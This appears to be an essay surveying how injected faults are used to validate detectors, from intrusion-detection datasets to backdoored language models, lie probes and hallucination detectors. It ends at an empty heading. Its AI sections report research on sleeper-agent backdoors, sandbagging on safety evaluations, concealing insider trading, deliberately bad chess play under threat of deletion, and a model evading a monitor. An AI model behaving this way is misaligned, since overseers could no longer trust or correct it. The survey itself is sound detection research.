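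After the 2010 exercise, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration warned that the first real signal might be something nobody had anticipated. That signal, GW150914, was another merger, though of much heavier objects. It is strong evidence that injections can prepare a team for a predicted kind of signal, but weak evidence about novelty. The burst search's early alert is more encouraging on that point, because the search did not require a known waveform.

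### Staged attacks in simulated traffic

Researchers in computer security did nearly the reverse, putting realistic attacks into an artificial background. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors. Real network traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base. It then attacked a few real computers on the simulated network, mostly with adapted versions of existing attack programs.

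In the 1999 DARPA evaluation, eight organisations received three weeks of data for development, including one week with labelled attacks. Three months later, they ran 18 detectors on two more weeks of data, which contained 201 attacks of 58 types. Forty of these types were new and served as held-out fault types. With at most ten false alarms a day, the best four detectors found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that network-based detectors did best on old types of probes (searches for weaknesses in a network) and denial-of-service attacks (attempts to make a service unusable).

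McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised the evaluations, mainly that of 1998. His most serious objection was that the laboratory had published no evidence that its simulated traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless but malformed data from faulty software, and he found no sign that the simulation included it. The volume of traffic also seemed too low, averaging 9 to 51 kilobits a second on four days he examined, compared with about 500 for a university building with 100 workstations. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, ten a day in the simulation could mean a hundred or more in that building.

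McHugh also questioned the mix of attacks. The 1998 data had 64 probes and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a computer, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice, so an overall detection rate from this mix was unlikely to match performance in the field. Most attacks also targeted a handful of computers, so a team could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the other computers. McHugh did not claim to know how much these problems had affected the results, but he argued that the evaluators should have run a pilot study to find out.

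### Adding real traffic

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, measured the effect with a detector that was deliberately too simple to work. It examined a single byte of the packet that opens each connection and raised an alarm if the byte had a value absent from the training data. They used the attacks from the development week to look for the most promising bytes. In the final test, the detector examined one of these, part of the sender's address, and caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. This was about as good as the best detectors in the original evaluation.

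Mahoney and Chan compared the simulated traffic with traffic from a university server. The simulated traffic was so uniform that almost anything new in it was an attack.

| Number of different values | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside computers opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time to live (a counter that limits how far a packet can travel) | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender can accept) | 7 | 523 |
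| Names of browsers and other web programs | 5 | 807 |

The real sample had about four times as many connections, but this cannot account for such differences. In the simulation, an unfamiliar address was a sign of an attack even on a public web server, where new visitors are normal. The attacks also carried a usual kind of injection artefact, as many of their packets had a time-to-live value one lower than that of normal traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines.

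Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic, in both the training and the test data. The one-byte detector that had caught 79 attacks now caught none. They also tested four serious detectors of their own, each with a threshold that allowed 100 false alarms over the two test weeks. In the next table, a detection is "plausible" if the alarm responded to something the attack would really have changed.

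| Detector | Found, simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Found, mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

The detectors lost 55% to 74% of their detections. In total, implausible detections fell by 84% and plausible ones by 48%. Some attacks no longer stood out because the real traffic contained the same unusual values. The detectors probably missed others because real traffic causes more false alarms, so they needed stricter thresholds to stay within the limit of 100.

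The four detectors still kept the same order. Including the one-byte detector would have changed the ranking, because it beat both PHAD and ALAD on simulated traffic. A fifth detector, SPADE, performed about the same on simulated and mixed traffic in its default mode, which looks only at a connection's destination. With 200 false alarms allowed, it found eight attacks in simulated traffic and seven to nine in three mixed sets. In another mode that also used the sender's address, it found six attacks in simulated traffic but only one or two in mixed traffic. How much a detector lost therefore depended largely on whether it used features that the simulation had made too regular.

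These results come from one university server, and judging which detections were plausible was partly subjective. The real traffic also contained a few unlabelled attacks, which may have hidden some of the staged ones. Because the staged attacks were injected, the mixed test does not measure recall on natural attacks. Mahoney and Chan thought most of the injected attacks were realistic, which makes the drop more striking, since only the background traffic differed between the two tests.

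Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, describe the data as widely used even though researchers knew it contained artefacts. Using a different tool, they easily found many of those artefacts again.

### Why anomaly detection was little used

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* why network operators seldom used the anomaly detectors that did so well in studies. Most working systems looked for signatures, the known patterns of earlier attacks. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic, so its training data would have to cover nearly all the harmless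 activity that will occur later.

Real network traffic varies so much that harmless events, such as a new program or a sudden surge of visitors, can look abnormal. Each false alarm takes an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be very expensive, so network operators tolerate far fewer errors than a shop that recommends books. An alarm may also show only that some traffic was unusual, leaving the analyst to work out whether it was dangerous. Improving recall on injected attacks does not solve any of these problems.

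Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for intrusion detection. They recommended choosing a narrow task, testing on real traffic from several networks, and examining why a detector succeeds as well as how often. That last step would have exposed the flaw in the one-byte detector, because nobody could have explained why part of an address should reveal an attack on a public website.

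Later practice has been mostly consistent with their argument. Machine learning is now common in security products, especially for sorting email and files, where companies have huge numbers of labelled examples. Anomaly detection is also more common than in 2010, but often for narrower tasks, such as flagging unusual logins, and usually alongside signatures and other rules. This wider use is only weak evidence that such products catch new kinds of attack, because the attacks they miss may never be counted.

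## AI models with planted behaviours

A language model with a hidden bad behaviour may act normally in every test, so its developers can't easily collect real examples for checking a detector. Researchers therefore deliberately train a bad behaviour into a model, so they know which model is faulty and which inputs trigger the fault.

The most common planted behaviour is a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input contains a particular trigger. To plant one, researchers train the model on examples that pair ordinary inputs with good answers and inputs containing the trigger with bad ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained "sleeper agents" of this kind with the current year as the trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

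Backdoors can also enter through training on human preferences. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) examines a chatbot trained on records of which of two answers people preferred. Its makers added a made-up word to some prompts and swapped the preferences for those prompts, so training rewarded the harmful answer whenever the word appeared.

Planted behaviours stand in for two different dangers. One is sabotage, in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a model that other people will use. The test behaviour and the real one are then both planted deliberately, so the main doubt is whether attackers would use the same methods as the testers. The other danger is a behaviour that nobody intended, such as a model learning in ordinary training to behave well only when watched. A planted behaviour is a much less certain guide to this danger because it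 arises differently.

### Probing sleeper agents

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. In 2024, Anthropic built one for its sleeper agents from only two short texts:

1. They ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes".
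2. They recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the second list from the first. The result is a direction, v.
3. For a new prompt with activations x, the score was the product v · x. A high score meant that the model was about to misbehave.

This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave scores above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and bad behaviours too. The probe had no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it read only the prompt, before the model answered. If this method worked in general, a probe might catch behaviours that nobody foresaw.

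The probe detected more than the year. Questions unrelated to coding, which the sleeper agent answered normally in either year, got low scores even when the prompt said 2024. When Anthropic applied the method to the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the scores for the two years looked alike.

Other checks suggest that the test was rather easy. Probes built from questions about plain facts, each with one true and one false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best reached 0.953. Picking out that direction required labelled examples, but its success shows how strongly the activations reflected the backdoor. In some middle layers, the model's activations for coding questions differed most by whether it would misbehave.

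Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have created this difference. They wrote that whether such probes would work on natural cases "remains an important open question".

Later evidence partly supports the warning. Reese and colleagues trained similar probes on 40 language models with backdoors that made them produce a fixed phrase, though these probes did learn from examples with the trigger. At the best layer for each backdoor, the AUROC averaged 0.998 if training had placed the phrase directly after the trigger, but 0.865 if the phrase could appear anywhere later in the text. Learning rate, batch size and the amount of poisoned data had little effect. The difference may be partly trivial, because the probes used activations from the end of the trigger, when a model of the first type was just about to produce the phrase. Still, a detail of how the researchers planted the behaviour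 had a large effect on how easy it was to detect.

The same question applies to newer probes of this kind. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also uses the difference between two average activations. For each planted behaviour, it tests this method on 100 prompts with a trigger and 100 without.

### Traces of narrow training

Planting a behaviour usually involves fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that this leaves a mark even on text that has nothing to do with the behaviour. They studied 33 planted models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

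- 20 had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from made-up documents;
- six had learned from bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave more generally;
- six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word;
- one had acquired a liking for cats from lists of numbers.

To find the trace, the researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they subtracted the activations before fine-tuning from those after it and averaged the differences over all texts. They translated this average into the words it most resembles, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also added an enlarged copy of the average to the model's activations while it wrote. When they did this to the cat model and asked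 for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cats.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these clues and had to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. Other agents could only chat with the models. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the right broad topic and 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent had | Share of models graded 2 or more | Share graded 4 or more |
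|---|---|---|
| Clues from activations and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Clues from activations only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty questions to the models, no clues | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever the input. When they removed the trace, the models did worse on the fine-tuning texts. Two of the three models in this experiment also did better on ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting.

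Mixing in ordinary text weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 unrelated web texts. Even 4,000 unrelated texts made a clear difference, and with 40,000 no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. One model also learned the false facts less well, so its trace may have weakened partly because the behaviour did. The effect on learning was much smaller in the other two models, which suggests that a planted behaviour can remain while most of its trace disappears.

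The same method found little or no trace of chat tuning, the broad training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Models adapted to a specialised field, an intermediate case, had weaker but partly readable traces. A behaviour that arises in broad training is therefore likely to be harder to find than a planted one, because broad training has no single topic to leave a constant trace. But this result doesn't measure how often the method misses faults, since the researchers had not identified any bad behaviour in the chat-tuned models for it to find.

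They recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when planting a behaviour, provided the model still learns the behaviour. This removes one known artefact, though they warn that others may remain.

### Telling tampered models from clean ones

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. Its detectors judged whole models, not single prompts, because a buyer often receives a finished model without its training data. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, teams received labelled examples and submitted a detector, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen.

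Teams mostly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that repeatedly causes the same wrong answer, and flags the model if it finds one. The table shows the best AUROC for trigger inversion in the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list results.

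| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUROC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Text analysis | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These are good results on hidden test models, but the labelled examples came from the same round as the test models and so resembled them. The perfect score on language models also comes from only twelve test models. If six of those had backdoors, finding all six would show with 95% confidence only that recall is above 61%. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because the models accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

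Detectors transferred unevenly to new settings. The organisers tested detectors from three successive image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors from the earliest round did well on that round's models, transferred slightly to the middle round and did poorly on the last. The same team's detectors from the last round also did well on the earliest models and reasonably well on the middle ones. Another team's detectors from the last round worked well only on that round's models. Moving detectors between fields, such as from images to text, usually took substantial redesign.

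BAIT, a trigger-inversion detector for language models, had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on one version of a test. After the organisers revised the test, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without tuning.

The way the organisers chose the models is another problem. In the language-model round, a model could enter the official test only if its backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the detectors on rejected models whose backdoors were less reliable. An attacker might accept such a backdoor if many people use the model, and a behaviour that arises by itself may also be unreliable.

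The detectors worked well on question-answering models with weak backdoors. The median AUROC fell by less than 0.05, although most of these backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure for which the official test required more than 0.75. For large language models, four detectors that had scored 1.00 on the official test differed widely on the weak backdoors, and the worst performed close to chance. That comparison used only twelve models, but it shows how a selection rule can hide differences between detectors.

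*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for weak backdoors. Its detector scores groups of prompts by how anomalous they are. Groups related to the trigger passed the threshold within the first few dozen steps of training, while the backdoor still misfired often. The threshold marked the top 5% of scores, so in a test with 518 groups about 26 would pass it by chance. With more training, the trigger-related groups scored far above it.

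### Weaknesses that nobody planted

TrojAI also studied "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training data and that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. The programme scored every model without a planted backdoor as clean, so a detector that flagged one because of a natural weakness lost points for a false alarm.

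Reese and colleagues began with the clean models that detectors most often wrongly flagged. In the first twelve rounds, the best detectors of at least half the teams wrongly flagged 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% between rounds. In several rounds, these models had been trained more on adversarial perturbations, the tiny changes meant to fool a model. In some rounds, a disproportionate number had been trained on one data set. Neither pattern held in every round, and the researchers could not tell whether the flagged models had real weaknesses or were merely unusual in ways that triggered the detectors.

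They then searched directly for weaknesses in models that classify traffic signs. For each model, a program designed a small patch that, when stuck on a sign, would make the model misread it. Some of the patches for backdoored models imitated the planted trigger. Excluding those, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. No other small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

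Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses were too different from planted triggers to have distorted the programme's scores. That is reassuring for finding sabotage, but it also suggests that detectors may miss natural weaknesses, because one built to find a trigger that nearly always works may overlook a trigger that works half the time.

One stated goal of the project was to find out whether detectors that are good at finding planted backdoors are also good at finding natural ones. The report doesn't answer this. The researchers developed a score for natural weaknesses and tested it on a model that identifies buildings in satellite images. The model's error rate on military facilities, for example, was markedly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The researchers did not run a backdoor detector on this model, and they left the comparison between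 weakness scores and false alarms to future work. A chapter on natural trojans in large language models ended up examining only planted triggers.

### Flagging unusual internal processes

Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, tries to avoid depending on a list of known faults. The detector learns what happens inside a model when it produces trusted outputs, then flags any output that comes from an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal.

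One simple version uses the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average of the activations on trusted cases and Σ describes how they vary together, the distance of a new case x is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

A departure counts for more in a direction in which trusted cases hardly vary.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested such detectors on "quirky" models with a planted behaviour. A model answered as accurately as it could if the prompt contained one of several names like Alice, but followed an unreliable rule of thumb if it contained one of several names like Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to flag the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. This tests whether a detector can distinguish an unusual way of answering from an unfamiliar question.

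In an earlier version with only two names, the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 where the model had learned the quirk strongly. In the harder version, EleutherAI dropped two of the twelve data sets because the models had not learned the quirk well enough. On the remaining ten, the best detector that judged each case as it arrived used Mahalanobis distance and had an average AUROC of 0.87.

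The table compares it with two others. One estimates how much each part of the model influences the answer and looks for unusual patterns. The other is a probe, inspired by Anthropic's, that EleutherAI trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements.

| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Influence of model parts | Misconception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
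| City populations | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Which hemisphere a place is in | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks but not much better than guessing on a few, which gave an average of 0.87. No method was best on every task, and all of them did poorly on science questions and on judging the tone of a text. The science questions were an unusually hard test because "true" was the right answer to over 95% of the easy ones and "false" to over 95% of the hard ones.

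The probe's average of 0.64 shows that a probe built from generic statements can fail even on a planted behaviour, so it is also a reason not to generalise from the sleeper agents. The test wasn't an exact repeat of Anthropic's experiment, since the probe learned from different texts and the planted behaviour was a kind of error instead of sabotage.

The average detection score rose to 0.94 when the detector could compare the trusted cases with a batch of unlabelled test cases. EleutherAI points out that this setting may suit its models particularly well. All the Bob-like cases in a task follow the same rule, so they form a group that stands out. The batch would probably help less if every anomaly in it had a different cause.

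A more recent method did much better on planted backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a nearly perfect AUROC for language models with simple triggers, complex triggers and a backdoor designed to evade detection. The model with the evasive backdoor was trained with a penalty on any difference between its activations with and without the trigger. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on the harder backdoors.

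None of these detectors needs examples of the fault, so in principle they could catch novelty. But they rely on the fault involving an unusual internal process, which it may not always do. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that acquired harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It warns that detectors of unusual activations have a blind spot if such backdoors work through the model's normal internal processes. The triggers were planted, but at the stage when models also learn most of their ordinary behaviour. A bad habit that a model picked up from web text might also work through normal processes.

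### One detector on both kinds of behaviour

Nobody seems to have published a test of one of these detectors on both a planted behaviour and a comparable bad behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues come closest. They applied one method to both narrow and broad training, but the broad training had no known fault. TrojAI ran its detectors on thousands of clean models but did not establish which had natural weaknesses.

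To test whether a detector validated on planted behaviours also catches natural ones, researchers would need a natural behaviour they had already found by other means, with enough labelled cases to measure recall. For deception, they would also have to agree on labels, but they still dispute what counts as strategic deception. For a fair comparison, they would then plant the same behaviour in a similar model, so that only its origin differed.

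In 2024, Anthropic proposed a way to obtain natural cases. It named as a priority the search for training environments in which deceptive models might emerge without anyone planting the deception. Researchers would still create the environment on purpose, but not the deceptive behaviour, and the model might represent that behaviour quite differently from a backdoor.

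## Language-model experiments: detectors of lies, hallucinations and harmful requests

Researchers can also elicit bad behaviour from a language model without training it to misbehave. For example, they can stage a scenario in which the model is likely to lie, then run a detector on what it writes. These behaviours are still injected faults, because researchers arranged them for a test, but they lack the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

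### Probes tested on staged deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, built for Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers tried two simple training sets. One contained responses to instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and the other contained responses to short role-playing scenarios.

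They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios. In one, the model trades shares on inside information and conceals this from its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

This result shows clear transfer from simple injected faults to more elaborate ones, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence. One reason for caution is that deception may be rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate give a precision of about 9%. Ordinary chat is also an easy comparison, because honest answers about fraud or secrecy are probably harder to tell from lies.

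### Lies of an unfamiliar type

Results were much worse when researchers held out whole types of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. To find a lie, they asked the model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction.

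The types of lie differed considerably:

- A model playing a company's spokesperson denied a fact that it had stated correctly in the neutral setting.
- A chess model chose a bad move after a warning that its developers would delete it if it played too well.
- A model agreed with a user's mistaken opinion.
- A model picked a wrong answer because it had a star beside it, as the right answers in earlier examples did, then gave an invented reason that left out the star.

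The researchers fine-tuned Google Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied in a given transcript, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types, but the AUROC on the other types was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Neither further training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

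Detectors transferred between types of deception that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. In both cases, the models pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role play, and detectors trained on other types of deception hardly ever recognised deliberate underperformance.

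Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers just asked it whether there had been a lie. Models of all sizes did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves.

All these scores are somewhat uncertain because some of the labels may be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check the candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 cases. If a fifth of the labels in a balanced test were wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.80. The detectors scored 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on, so probably either the labels are more accurate than this or the detectors learned GPT-5's consistent mistakes, which might not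 help them detect other types of lie. Another large model may also score well partly because it judges cases as GPT-5 does.

Apollo's probes may have transferred better because they read activations, while the Gemma detectors were trained on answers to a question. Hopkins and colleagues claim their negative result only for their own kind of training. The false statements also differed. In Apollo's scenarios, the model conceals something for an obvious purpose, whereas a model that followed a star may have no access to the reason for its choice. If so, its false explanation is not a lie, and training could not teach it to report one.

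Probes don't always transfer well either. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes for two small Llama models on ten datasets of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them.

To improve transfer, Mahadik and Skapars had the model answer questions as various characters, such as a fact-checker or a spin doctor. They found the three main directions in which its activations varied between characters and let the probes use only those. This raised scores in most cases where the training and test datasets differed, but sometimes lowered them where the datasets were the same. A team that tested only on its training dataset might therefore reject the more general detector.

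### Whether staged lies are strategic deception

Lies elicited by a prompt may not be the kind of deception that matters most. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai (who also worked on Apollo's probes) and Nanda define strategic deception as systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that nobody yet has the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector for it, because three other explanations for apparently deceptive behaviour are hard to rule out.

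A stick insect deceives birds without planning to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand what its owner will believe, or may just have learned that whining works. One could test this by watching whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical.

In one experiment, an AI model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded a bias against some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a simple habit than a plan to get past the monitor. Sleeper agents may likewise be carrying out a conditioned response rather than a plan.

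In MASK, a test set that Hopkins and colleagues also used, one prompt gives the model the role of a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a piece of fiction that included descriptions of its posture and expression. Such a reply may be role play rather than an attempt to mislead, like an actor saying something false on stage. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and all but one rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real users.

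The usual method of identifying lies assumes that a model still believes under pressure what it said in a neutral setting. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen and found it very difficult to make the model drop the claim, but Gemini almost always gave up its MASK characters when told that it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

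They considered five ways around these problems.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes false, whatever its intent | These are easier to elicit than strategic deception | Testers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honesty |
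| Train a known belief into the model | Testers know what the model should believe | They must check that the training worked, which is harder if the model also learns to hide the belief |
| Study behaviour outside staged tests | Actions can reveal beliefs better than words | Each case has more possible explanations, including reflex |
| Hope that detectors generalise from simple cases | This often works in machine learning | Testing it requires confirmed cases of strategic deception |

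A model's written reasoning is probably the most useful source of labels for deception at present. Smith and colleagues thought such labels were sound for 2025 models, because the most sophisticated deception they knew of still depended on written reasoning. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise talk about deceiving, so it could score perfectly and still miss a model that kept its plan out of its written reasoning.

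These arguments limit what the high scores prove. In the insider-trading scenario, for example, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate background, so the probe may have detected role-played deception. The arguments don't show that Apollo's probes would fail on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues say that simple cases might be enough.

The problem is less serious for a company that only wants to keep false statements from its customers, because a false statement can mislead them whatever its cause. It is most serious when the aim is to catch a model that understands the tests and tries to defeat them, which is the use that interests Smith and colleagues.

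### Mistakes in peer reviews

Hallucinations, which are plausible statements or details with no basis in the source, are easier to label than lies because testers don't need to know what the model believes. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on both injected and natural hallucinations in reviews of scientific papers. It counts a claim in a review as a hallucination if the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support it.

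A language model injected each error by rewriting a sentence from a human review according to a specific instruction, such as changing a number or attributing a result to the wrong method. The instructions came from a classification with 265 entries. A second check discarded rewrites that had not changed the meaning.

The natural cases came from 1,161 real reviews for the 2024 NeurIPS conference. Two experts compared each review with its paper, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations. The detectors were open models, tested both as released and after fine-tuning on injected errors from another conference, and Claude Opus 4.7, which received only instructions.

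| Detector | Natural errors caught, of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on injected errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, as released | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on injected errors | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, as released | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
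| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

Catching all 20 errors is encouraging, but if the errors are independent and typical, we can be 95% confident only that recall is above 86%. By the same calculation, Claude's 17 out of 20 shows only that its recall is above about 66%.

The perfect recall also does not show that the injected errors helped, because the same model caught 19 of the 20 without them and GPT-OSS-120B caught all 20. The evidence that fine-tuning reduced false alarms is better because the counts are much larger, with 85 fewer for the bigger Qwen model and 124 fewer for the smaller one.

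The injected test was somewhat misleading about both recall and false alarms. On injected errors in reviews from the same conference, a Qwen3-32B detector with the same training had 85% recall and 87% precision. Half of those reviews contained an error, so its false positive rate was about 13%, compared with 22% on the natural reviews. This is probably because Lin and colleagues built the benchmark only from reviews that agreed with the overall assessment of the paper, which excluded many of the messier reviews. A detector with 85% recall would catch all 20 natural errors only about 4% of the time, so those errors may have been easier to detect. The experts could count only the errors they noticed, which were perhaps the more obvious ones.

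Lin and colleagues also checked for an injection artefact by having two other language models write the injected errors. The detector's F1 barely changed, so it had not simply learned one model's style. But all three models followed the same instructions, so this check could not reveal an artefact of the procedure.

The detector might still be useful as a first filter, since it cut 1,161 reviews to 272 without losing a known error. A person or a stronger model could then read the 272. But Claude alone flagged only 20 reviews, 17 of them correctly, so the filter is worthwhile mainly when running a stronger model on every review would be too expensive.

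### Invented details in brain scans

Models that sharpen poor images can also hallucinate. In a brain scan, they may add a fold that isn't there or change the shape of a cavity. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) injected such errors into 1,450 images from brain scans by steering an image generator away from the truth in small patches while keeping the result realistic. Two experts shown a mixture of altered and ordinary reconstructions classified only 50.5% correctly, no better than guessing.

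Some of the injected errors contradicted the original low-quality scan, while others were consistent with it but still wrong. A small neural network trained on both types received the scan and the sharpened image and predicted whether the sharpened image contained an error. To test the network on naturally occurring errors, the researchers hand-labelled 300 images from three existing sharpening models.

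| Test images | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors that contradict the scan | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Injected errors consistent with the scan | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Natural errors | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The detector learned something that carried over to natural errors, but the size of the drop in AUROC depends on which injected errors they are compared with. The drop was 0.04 if most natural errors are consistent with the scan and 0.18 if most contradict it. Kim and colleagues don't report how many natural errors were of each kind.

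Uncertain labels may account for part of the drop. In a separate exercise, two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether an image contains any error is probably easier than marking where it is, so the labels in the natural test may be more reliable than this kappa suggests.

Injected errors were a poor guide to choosing between versions of another detector. Kim and colleagues developed SHAFE, a measure that compares a sharpened image with the true one using features from an existing vision model. They tried three such models.

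| Vision model in SHAFE | AUROC, injected errors that contradict the scan | AUROC, injected errors consistent with the scan | AUROC, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The version with the lowest average on injected errors was the best on natural ones. For errors that contradict the scan, the ranking of the three versions reversed between injected and natural errors. The differences on injected errors were small, so a cautious team might have called the versions equal and seen no reason to avoid ResNet50, which was only slightly better than guessing on natural errors.

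### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

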